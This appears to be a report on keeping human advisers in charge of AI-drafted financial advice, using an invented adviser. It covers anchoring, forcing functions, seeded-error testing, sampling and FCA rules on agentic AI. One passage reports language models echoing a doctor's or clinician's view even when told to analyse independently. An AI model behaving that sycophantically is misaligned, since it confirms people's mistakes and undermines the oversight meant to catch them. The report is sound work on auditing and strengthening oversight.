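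Ranking individual advisers is risky because each makes few dismissals. The bail researchers could not reliably say which judges were good, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge. An adviser who makes ten dismissals a year and is right 80% of the time will get four or more wrong in about one year in eight, and none wrong in about one year in nine. Grouping dismissals by the reason given would be more useful to a firm. If "client has other savings" proved wrong in a third of cases across the firm, every adviser should check the savings before using that reason again.

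## Which design choices keep the adviser making the decision?

An override procedure helps only if the adviser notices something worth overriding, and nothing on Colin's screen gave him a reason to object. A firm can change what he sees, when he sees it and how long he has to think about it.

The most promising designs make the adviser read the original notes or question the client before seeing the AI's draft, to gather information the AI may lack. Explanations and confidence scores are easier to add but do less to keep the adviser making the decision. The evidence again comes from studies of doctors, online volunteers and other groups rather than financial advisers.

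### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Seeing the AI's answer first can anchor an adviser's judgement. An adviser who has already written down a provisional view can compare the AI's answer with it.

The best recent test of the order of work gives this idea only limited support. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The three-point gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

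However, the AI scored nearly 90% on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so early deference was usually wise. An adviser most needs an independent view when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not examine those cases separately.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. Holding on to a first view therefore protects people from bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice. The protection is incomplete, too. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues all recorded an answer first, yet they often abandoned a correct one when a source seemed to support the AI's mistake.

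The AI can also base its answer on the human's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, and 3% when it wasn't. This happened even though the AI had been told to analyse the case independently first. A firm should therefore let the software finish its analysis before giving it the adviser's view. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests a similar separation, as yet untested, because a clinician's mistake could shape the model's answer, which would then seem to confirm the mistake.

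In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the AI's output and its sources, then check the output and sign a reasoned conclusion. They have not tested whether this improves judgement, and they warn that a mistaken first estimate can also anchor the accountant's judgement.

The source of an adviser's provisional view matters more than its timing. If Colin writes his after reading only the AI summary, he will repeat its omission. If he writes it from the original notes or after speaking to the client, he may know something the AI doesn't. Even a form he fills in from memory could help, because a question about when the client next needs a large sum might make him realise he doesn't know. The form should accept "unknown", or he will guess.

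The extra time is modest. Doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions.

### Questions that interrupt the adviser

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes a person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. One design hid the AI's suggestion until the participant asked for it, another asked for the participant's own answer before showing the suggestion, and the third made participants wait 30 seconds. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

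On questions the AI got wrong, participants found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with an AI that gave explanations, and 27% when a forcing design was added to the explanations. The forcing designs therefore recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost with explanations alone. Across all questions, forcing did no better than explanations alone. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

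Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans and drafts by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. Participants had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, consider what would happen if a step changed, do both, or do neither. People asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked what-if questions, but not clearly fewer than people asked nothing. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely to give accurate feedback than the group asked nothing. Because the results changed direction with the analysis,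 they are weak grounds for adding many such prompts to an adviser's screen.

A firm should probably ask the adviser very few questions and choose ones the adviser can't answer from the AI's text. An adviser could answer "Have you considered capacity for loss?" with one click, but "When did the client last tell us when she needs this money?" requires a date and a source. Answering it would take about a minute, though after a few hundred cases the adviser might start typing the date of the latest meeting without checking.

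### Explanations and confidence scores

Having the AI explain its recommendation may not help the adviser judge it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their performance any more than the recommendation alone did.

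Language models write more persuasive explanations than older systems did. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study by Xu and colleagues in which people judged images of skin conditions. A wrong AI answer reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, or by 21.1% if it came with a written explanation. Doctors were less swayed by wrong explanations. They were no more accurate when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the AI's answer, but their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

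Other researchers have found explanations more useful. LMU Klinikum (2026) reports that in a radiology study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), step-by-step explanations helped doctors evaluate the AI's recommendations, while short answers and bare lists could encourage misplaced confidence. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when an algorithm chose the most informative parts of a language model's analysis for them.

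The effort needed to check an answer may explain part of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. Colin could check "This assumes she will need no more than £40,000 before she is 66" with one phone call, but he would have to go back through the whole file to check "The fund matches her long-term goals". The software should therefore list the assumptions that would change the recommendation if they were false, and leave out text that only promotes the recommendation.

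Confidence scores have a similar weakness. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, an explanation that also showed when the AI's confidence was low did no better than an explanation alone. Huang and colleagues point out that the probability a language model assigns to its words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct.

Qazi and colleagues had more success with an accuracy score and traffic light, perhaps because other models supplied the traffic light. But the combined benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9, and running several models costs more.

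### Which cases need the full file?

An adviser can't read everything for every client, so the firm needs a way to decide which cases go to the adviser. *Learning to defer* is a method in which software learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), describes a breast cancer system by Wilder and colleagues that focused on cases pathologists found hard and learned when to refer cases to them.

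The basic rule compares expected costs. For a given case, e_AI is the chance that the AI is wrong, e_H is the chance that the person is wrong, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of the person's time. The software should pass the case to the person when:

e_AI × L > e_H × L + c

Rearranged, this becomes:

e_AI − e_H > c / L

A person must make the recommendation in financial advice, so a firm can use the rule to decide whether that person reads the notes or only the summary. Here, e_AI is the chance of missing a suitability gap when working from the summary, and e_H is the chance of missing it after reading the notes.

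If the £50 cost of a false alarm in the earlier example is for half an hour of an adviser's time, forty minutes of reading costs about £67. The reading is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a missed gap by more than 1.2 percentage points when £5,400 is at stake, or by more than 13 points when £500 is at stake. At the flagging tool's looser setting, 1.4% of unflagged cases had a gap, so reading the full file would barely cover its cost on an average unflagged case even if the adviser caught every gap.

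The weak point is e_AI, because a tool that never received the meeting note has no basis for rating this case as risky. A firm can route cases more safely by facts about the recommendation, such as how much of the client's money it ties up and whether she can reverse it. Mills expects retail finance to work similarly, with more automation for routine, reversible tasks and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome.

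Huang and colleagues also suggest splitting each case into smaller tasks. Software can compare £60,000 with £40,000, because anyone can recompute the answer. The adviser should decide whether "may stop work" amounts to a plan, because more than one reading is defensible.

Disagreement between a person and an AI could also trigger closer review. Berger and colleagues examined a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. The second person settles 70% of those disagreements correctly, so the method is right 82.6% of the time.

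Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, it did nearly 12 points worse than ordinary AI advice. It needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the task.

In an advice firm, a second reviewer should check the evidence but leave the decision with the adviser, who must justify the recommendation and so can't simply be outvoted. Agreement between the adviser and the AI is also weak evidence that the recommendation is sound if both relied on the same incomplete summary.

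### Time, authority and training

Mills warns that oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded or lack the right information. Experimental evidence on time pressure is limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but suggests the study may have had too few cases to detect an effect. Colin's problem is clear without that evidence, because he has fifteen minutes to do forty minutes of reading.

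A caseload limit should be set in minutes of review rather than number of cases. An adviser who may take twenty cases a day, whatever their difficulty, has a reason to rush the hard ones. The limit gives advisers time to read each file but doesn't ensure that they do, and it costs the firm money in salaries or lost sales.

Colin also needs a way to stop a case. He should be able to press a "hold" button without a manager's permission, and the report should then stay unsent until somebody resolves the question. If it goes out automatically after 48 hours, the button only delays it. No experiment cited here isolates the effect of such a button, and delays can annoy clients or cost them money, but without it the report goes out whether or not Colin approves it.

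Training should cover the mistakes this particular tool makes. *Same Person, Different Advice* cites research finding that a client's stated risk tolerance affects language models' advice about three times as strongly as it affects human advisers' advice. Ross and Lo found that the models can neglect the client's resources, time horizon and need for accessible money. Those facts make the five-year fund unsuitable for the invented client, and an adviser who knows about this weakness can check them first.

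General AI courses are less reassuring, since the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still followed planted errors after their training. Lessons about a tool's failures also go out of date when the vendor changes the model, so the firm would have to repeat its tests and training after major updates.

### Judging advisers on how they decided

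A firm can judge its advisers by how their recommendations turn out or by how they reached them. Results alone are a poor guide, because most recommendations are sound and an adviser who signed them all unread would usually look right. Better decisions may also take time to show up in results. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that, in a large trial, an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

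Under process accountability, Colin would have to show how he established when the client needed her money. This fits his personal duty to act with skill, care and diligence. The firm still has its own duty to the client, who can complain about an unsuitable recommendation even if Colin followed every step.

The evidence for it is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but the airline pilots in the earlier study did no better when researchers made them accountable. Monitoring can also change behaviour for the wrong reasons. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes concern about image as a barrier to using AI. In its experiment, an HR evaluator could see how much some workers relied on AI. If Colin's manager tracks how often he agrees with the software, he may disagree just to appear independent.

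Huang and colleagues warn that compulsory checks can become a formality. A manager could reduce this risk by picking two of Colin's cases each month and asking him to explain them. The manager would learn more from his explanations than from ticked boxes.

### The invented case, screen by screen

Suppose Colin's firm combines the more promising choices in one workflow. The times below are estimates of what each step adds for an adviser who currently reads only the summary.

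1. **Routing (no adviser time).** The software has drafted a recommendation but keeps it hidden. A fixed rule detects that the draft would tie up £150,000 of the client's £190,000 for five years, and sends the case for full review. The rule could miss her if the file wrongly listed another £400,000 in savings.
2. **Colin's own view (3 minutes).** A form asks when she will stop work, what large sums she will need in the next five years, and how he knows. He writes "unknown" for both. The form would help less if he copied the later retirement age from her old paperwork and treated it as settled.
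3. **The original notes (40 minutes).** The screen lists every document, including any the software couldn't read. Colin finds the old note, with its possible retirement at 63 and the £60,000 for her home. He would miss it if he skimmed, or if someone had filed it under another client's name.
4. **The AI's summary and flags (4 minutes).** The software produced these without seeing Colin's view. The screen shows that he has recorded a possible need for £60,000 and the summary has not. If he had missed the note as well, the two would match and the screen would look reassuring.
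5. **The client (5 minutes).** Colin rings to ask when she hopes to stop work and what she expects to spend. She says she still wants to adapt her home. This is the best chance of learning about the plan if the note has vanished from the file, though she could forget to mention it or not want to discuss it.
6. **The draft recommendation (3 minutes).** Colin now sees the five-year fund and the assumption that she needs no more than £40,000 before 66. He can approve, change or hold the draft, and the software preselects none of these. He changes it to a fund she can sell on any day.
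7. **The record (3 minutes).** He writes down what he read, what she said and why he departed from the draft. If he and the AI still disagree, a second adviser spends half an hour on the evidence, but Colin makes the final decision.

The full review adds 58 minutes of Colin's time. If a third of such cases go to a second adviser, that adds another ten minutes on average. A third is close to the average rate of disagreement in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed.

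Most recommendations don't need all this. A firm could use three depths of review:

| Review | Example | What the adviser does before signing | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Adding £2,000 to a fund the client already holds and can sell on any day | Records a short view and checks the flags | 2 minutes |
| Standard | Switching a pension between funds she can sell on any day | Also reads the latest meeting note and compares it with the summary | 10 minutes |
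| Full | Tying up most of her money, or giving up a guarantee | Completes all seven screens | 68 minutes, including the second adviser |

A case should get a deeper review if it has a serious flag or could leave the client with a cost she can't recover. Even an investment that is easy to sell may leave her with a tax bill. The firm should also add up recent recommendations, so that a rule covering a single £150,000 purchase also covers two purchases of £75,000.

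If half the cases get a light review, 40% a standard one and 10% a full one, reviews add an average of just under 12 minutes per case, including one minute of the second adviser's time. Colin currently spends 15 minutes on each case, so he could handle about 17 a day instead of 30.

### Do these checks make advice unaffordable?

One objection to these checks is that they add back the cost that firms adopted AI to cut. Few people already pay for advice, and Mills reports that £300 billion is in low-interest accounts. Someone who can't afford an adviser may leave her savings there, or ask a chatbot and have no firm to complain to if it is wrong. An audit of the firm's files would not reveal that harm because she never became a client.

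Checking AI output takes time. In one trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to do them.

The checks can leave part of the time saved intact. If the summary tool saves forty minutes of reading per case, it saves about 667 hours over 1,000 cases. The three-level system uses about 197 of those hours and leaves 470, or roughly 70%. At £100 an hour, the checks cost an average of £20 per case.

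A full review costs about £113, which is less than 4% of the £3,000 fee for moving £150,000. It pays for itself if it prevents a £5,400 loss in more than about one case in 48. For a client investing £10,000 at the same 2% rate, the fee would be only £200, and a full review would cost more than half of that. A standard review would cost about £17.

The objection therefore succeeds against a firm that gives every case the full review. Each case would need 68 extra minutes of review against a saving of 40, so advice would cost more than it did before AI. The objection also has force against firms whose advice is mostly hard to reverse. If the remaining cases kept the same mix of light and standard reviews, the saving would disappear once about 55% of all cases needed a full review. A firm that specialises in retirement advice could easily exceed that. It might still save time on drafting reports,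 but it shouldn't set its fees or caseloads by assuming that its advisers will read less.

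## How can a firm tell whether oversight works, and what should it do if it fails?

A firm that pays for careful reviews still has to check whether its advisers catch the AI's mistakes. It can have an independent reviewer re-examine randomly chosen files, and plant known mistakes in test material to count how many the advisers find. Review times and override rates are cheaper to collect, but a careful adviser and a careless one can produce the same figures.

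If advisers miss too many mistakes, the firm can strengthen their reviews, use the tool for fewer tasks, check only a sample of cases, or let the software advise clients directly, with the firm responsible for the results. The right choice depends mostly on which mistakes the advisers missed and whether a client could recover from them.

### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose the invented client complains two years after Colin approved the five-year fund. To find out what went wrong, the firm has to reconstruct what he had in front of him when he signed. It needs six records:

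1. **The source documents** as they stood that day, including scans the software couldn't read.
2. **The AI's output** in its original wording, with the model version, the firm's instructions to it and a list of the documents it received.
3. **What Colin saw and when**, including whether he opened the notes before or after the draft.
4. **His edits** to the summary and the draft.
5. **Flags and overrides**, with his reasons and evidence.
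6. **The final report**, and a note or recording of what the client told him.

The AI's output is the easiest of these to lose. If the firm runs her file through the tool again after two years of updates, the new summary may well include the old meeting note, but the firm still won't know what was in the summary Colin read. Mills points out that models now update continuously instead of on fixed release dates, and that a useful answer isn't enough if the firm can't reconstruct the basis for it. The list of documents matters too, because it shows whether the model left the note out or never received it.

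The record-keeping rules don't mention prompts or model versions. The FCA's general rules require orderly records that let the regulator check whether a firm complied. Under the current COBS 9, a firm must keep suitability records for at least five years if the advice concerned a personal pension, and indefinitely if it concerned a pension transfer. A firm would be unwise to delete an AI draft the adviser rejected, though it might argue that the draft isn't a suitability record. A client generally has six years from the advice to complain to the ombudsman, or three years from when she should have realised she had cause to complain, if that is later. A firm that kept the invented client's records for only five years would delete them when she was 66, just as her money became available and while she could still complain.

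Even a complete log can't always show whether Colin read the note. If he had it open for only four seconds, he didn't read it, but if it was open for forty minutes, he may have read it or been away from his desk.

### Six measures and how people can game them

| Measure | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Approvals too fast to involve any reading | An open document isn't a read one | Leave the file open |
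| Edit rate | Drafts that go out untouched | Most edits may be matters of style | Change a few words in every draft |
| Override rate | Sudden changes, or advisers who differ widely | A low rate fits both good AI and inattentive advisers | Reject harmless suggestions |
| Independent file review | Unsuitable advice and missing information | The reviewer may rely on the same incomplete file | Tidy the files first, or choose which ones to submit |
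| Client outcomes | Harm that reached clients | Results arrive late and depend on markets | Settle complaints informally and leave them out of the count |
| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that advisers catch | The result covers only mistakes like the planted ones | Learn to recognise the fakes, or hold every case |

The override rate is the most tempting measure because the software collects it automatically. Suppose that at both Ruth's firm and Colin's firm, advisers override the AI in 20 of 1,000 cases.

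| | Ruth's firm | Colin's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 18 | 18 |
| Mistakes the advisers missed | 2 | 82 |

Both firms have an override rate of 2%, and 90% of the overrides at each were right. But Ruth's colleagues caught 90% of the AI's mistakes, while Colin's caught only 18%. The override log can't be used to tell the two firms apart because it doesn't record how often the AI was wrong. Changes in the override rate are still worth investigating. If it fell from 8% to 2% in the month after a vendor's update, somebody should find out whether the tool had improved or the advisers were checking less carefully.

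Client outcomes take a long time to appear and depend partly on chance, which limits their use even though they seem like the most direct measure of oversight. Suppose a client who needs her savings for building work is advised to put them in a five-year fund. If the fund does well and she postpones the work, the unsuitable advice will look like a success. A firm can get an earlier signal by asking clients after six months whether they have needed money they couldn't withdraw.

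An independent file review is more informative if the reviewer reads the original documents before the AI summary. Otherwise the reviewer can miss what the summary left out, as Colin did. The reviewer should also ring some of the clients, because they may have plans that nobody recorded in the file.

### Lessons from airport security

Many airports have long used seeded errors to test their security officers. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the added image.

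Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the scores reflect real skill. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on the fakes tended to do better in the covert tests. An earlier study they cite found a modest link in one dataset and none in another, so the result is encouraging but may not hold everywhere.

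The test needed a lot of fakes to tell officers apart. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. It took about 100 fakes per officer to reach 0.7, which Buser and colleagues treat as a minimum for rough sorting. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. They also give the standard formula for how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

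new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test. A test with 20 seeded errors is a fifth as long as one with 100. If financial advice behaved like baggage screening, the shorter test's reliability would be (0.2 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.32, and roughly two-thirds of the differences between advisers' scores would be due to luck. A reliability of 0.8 would require about 170 seeded errors per adviser.

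Advisers handle far fewer cases than security officers screen bags. The software at this airport aimed to put fakes in 2.9% of bags. If a firm planted errors in 3% of Ruth's cases and she handled five cases a day, she would need about three years to see 100 planted errors. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, but an advice firm would rarely have enough data to do that fairly.

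Seeded errors may also make people better at finding real ones. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched screens of L shapes for a letter T that appeared only 10% of the time. They missed fewer Ts when the researchers added extra screens with feedback, whether all or only half of those screens contained a T, and their false alarms did not clearly increase. A later experiment suggested that the extra screens worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Becker and colleagues also cite a study in which making people wait before answering did not remove the problem, which is a reason to doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would help much.

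But when the students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra screens. A firm that plants only wrong ages may therefore train advisers to check ages but not to notice missing meeting notes. The planted errors should match the mistakes the firm's own tool makes and include plenty of omissions.

The planted sentences should also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers judged that 24% of a representative sample of fake threats had visual artefacts. Someone who can spot a fake by its blurred edges can score well without being good at finding bombs. An adviser could do the same if the planted sentences were in a different style from the rest of the summary.

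Planting errors in live cases is risky because an error could reach a client or stay in the client's record. Firms can more safely use closed files, changing details so that advisers don't recognise them. The test should include some files without errors, because otherwise an adviser who holds every case would get a perfect score.

### What two samples can prove

Suppose a firm picks 300 files at random from the past year, and an independent reviewer finds no unsuitable advice in any of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all 300 files are sound is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%:

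(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.049

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. At a firm that advises 10,000 clients a year, that could still mean up to about 100 unsuitable recommendations. If the reviewer had found one failure instead of none, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer spots every failure. A reviewer who notices only half of them could pass all 300 files when the true failure rate was nearly 2%. Files that the reviewer can't judge shouldn't count as passes, so the firm should report them separately, as the FCA did in its 2024 review.

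A clean overall result is also weak evidence about the riskiest cases. If only 10% of the firm's recommendations tie up most of a client's money or give up a guarantee, the 300 files will include about 30 of them. Finding no failures among those 30 shows only that their failure rate is probably below 9.5%. A firm that mainly worries about restricted funds should take a separate, larger sample of files recommending them.

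At two hours a file, the 300 reviews would take 600 hours. That is more than the 470 hours that the firm with 1,000 cases in the earlier example saved after subtracting the time spent on checks. A firm with 10,000 cases could spare the time more easily. Smaller firms could spread the sample over several years, although the early results would be less relevant if the model changed during that time.

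The second sample tests a person. An adviser reviews files containing 20 seeded errors and catches 12, a catch rate of 60%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the tool leaves something important out of 50 summaries in every 1,000, and this adviser catches real omissions as often as planted ones, the adviser would miss between 11 and 31 of those 50. With 60 catches out of 100, the interval would narrow to 50% to 69%.

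A wide interval can still be enough to act on. If the firm had decided beforehand that advisers must catch 80% of errors before it would rely on their review, this result falls short even after allowing for chance. But the result isn't enough to discipline the adviser, because if 25 advisers all had a true catch rate of 80%, on average nearly one would score 12 or lower by chance. The firm should first look at which errors advisers missed as a group, and whether they had the time and documents to find them.

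### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

The usual response to a poor result is to retrain the reviewers. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the problem goes deeper. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition. He found two flaws in them:

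- Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
- The promise of human oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. It gives agencies a false sense of security, and lets them and their vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

Colin's firm shows how this could happen in financial advice. Its executives might not have bought a tool that loses old meeting notes if they had expected it to work unsupervised. They felt able to buy it because an adviser would check every case, but the adviser had fifteen minutes and no access to the notes.

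Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision, and show evidence that people can oversee it and make better decisions with it. Without enough evidence, the agency shouldn't use the algorithm for that decision, even with a human in the loop. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before it could start. Green doesn't want to ban algorithms or let them run without oversight.

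He writes about governments, but says much of the analysis also applies elsewhere. An advice firm could adopt the first stage fairly directly by comparing advisers with and without the tool on closed files, measuring how many seeded errors they catch, and writing down in advance what result would make it stop using the tool. The second stage is harder to copy because a private firm has no voters. Its board could approve the justification, but the board also benefits from the savings, so an outside reviewer should see the test results too.

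There are good objections to applying Green's argument to financial advice. A firm has to compensate a client for unsuitable advice, so it can't pass all the consequences to the adviser. Advisers can also learn things the software doesn't know by asking the client, which many people in oversight experiments couldn't do. A firm that waited for published evidence about advisers might wait years, while its clients continued to get advice from people who also miss things.

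The first objection is weaker than it looks, because many clients never complain. The second applies only to advisers who ring their clients. The third is a reason for firms to run their own tests, which they can do on old files before any client is at risk. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green was still pointing out three years later that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, which is also Colin's situation.

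### Four ways to respond

Regulators already recognise alternatives to having a person approve every case. According to Freshfields, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has identified six forms of human oversight. They range from direct approval of every decision, through reviewing only exceptions, to high-level command, and include a "kill switch" for immediate intervention. An advice firm whose reviewers have failed a test has four main options.

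**Strengthening the case-by-case review** makes most sense when the test reveals a fault that the firm can fix. If advisers caught the false statements but missed the omissions, they may need the original notes more than another course on AI. The best argument for this option is that the adviser can find out what nobody wrote down. For the invented client, a five-minute call could prevent a £5,400 loss. After making the change, the firm should repeat the test with new errors, since advisers who failed with fifteen minutes may also fail with an hour.

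**The firm could use the tool for fewer tasks.** It could stop using client summaries for restricted funds but keep them for small additions to funds that clients can sell on any day. It could also use AI to find and list documents without summarising them, or to draft the report after the adviser has decided. These limits protect clients even if advisers never become more vigilant. But people reading unaided also miss things, so a firm that abandons a good tool may end up with more suitability gaps. The firm should compare reading with and without the tool on the same files.

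If advisers add little to routine cases, the firm could let them approve most of these quickly and use the time saved to examine a sample thoroughly. The pooled experiments described earlier partly support this, because people working with AI often did worse than the AI alone. But a sample protects clients mainly through what the firm learns from it. If 20 bad recommendations got through in 1,000 cases, a random check of 100 would find about two. The other 18 clients would benefit only if the firm worked out what those two had in common and searched the remaining files for it. Sampling therefore suits advice that the firm can still reverse when it finds the problem.

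**A firm could let the software advise and be solely accountable for the advice.** UK rules already allow an authorised firm to give personal recommendations through software. The strongest argument for doing so is that most people get no advice at all, so for someone with £10,000, the fair comparison may be with a savings account or an unregulated chatbot. It is also more honest than Colin's arrangement, because no adviser takes the blame for a decision they didn't control and the firm can't treat a signature as a safeguard. There is some demand for it, as one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, according to Mills, with interest strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments. However, 67% were concerned about a lack of protection.

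The evidence on quality doesn't yet justify giving the invented client AI-only advice. In the King's College London comparison with 190 professional advisers, the researchers concluded that AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk. Ross and Lo found that most models, though not the most capable one, relied heavily on stated risk tolerance. Both studies assessed portfolios for fictional clients, and there appears to be no published test of how often a current model, acting alone, would give advice that meets the UK's suitability rules.

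Human advice is not a reliable benchmark either, as the studies of Canadian advisers showed. A model could do better than human advisers on charges and consistency and still fail this client by not asking when she plans to retire. A useful test would therefore have the client mention the £60,000 only if the model asks about her plans, because including the figure in the prompt would mostly test subtraction.

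A firm can respond differently for different kinds of work. On present evidence, fully automated advice is easiest to defend for small, reversible investments from a short list of products. Sampling could work for routine changes where an adviser still makes the recommendation. For advice that ties up most of a client's money, the firm should either strengthen the review or remove the AI summary from it. If advisers still miss too many seeded errors when they have the notes and enough time, the firm should remove the summary.

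### When people only approve or observe

Accountability comes under more strain as the human moves from doing the work to approving it, and according to Mills the strain is greatest when the human only observes the results. The review warns that it will not be enough to say a person is "in the loop". Firms will have to specify what that person should do, what information they get, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge or escalate a problem.

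The review's examples show who that person might be. At the consultant stage, software compares products across the market, and an adviser directs it and signs off. At the approver stage, software switches savings accounts, and the customer authorises each step. At the observer stage, software manages balances and bills while the customer monitors it. Neither of the later examples involves an adviser, so the last human check may be a customer with no training who came to the service because she found the decision difficult. Her approval can show that she consented, but it is poor evidence that the product suits her.

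The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, applies to this kind of service. Albu (2026) describes it in detail in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand the system's level of autonomy, its risks and the controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress.

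For an advice firm, stress could mean a week of falling markets in which hundreds of clients ask to move their pensions. A check that works at five cases a day may not work at thirty, so the firm should test its advisers at the busiest workload it would allow. The firm also needs someone with the authority to switch the agent off.

The statement also covers companies that see themselves as technology providers rather than financial firms. They may still need authorisation for activities such as financial advice. If a company's chatbot recommended the five-year fund to the invented client based on her circumstances, the company might need the FCA's permission. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back them with operational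 safeguards. O'Hanlon (2026) reported six days later, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the regulator had said agents need clear limits to protect consumers and had outlined good and poor practice.

Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own AI agents. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Suppose the client tells her agent to find a better return on her pension, and it accepts the five-year fund from the firm's software. Both systems may have stayed within their limits, but neither has asked her when she wants to stop work. The firm would still have to find this out before recommending the fund.
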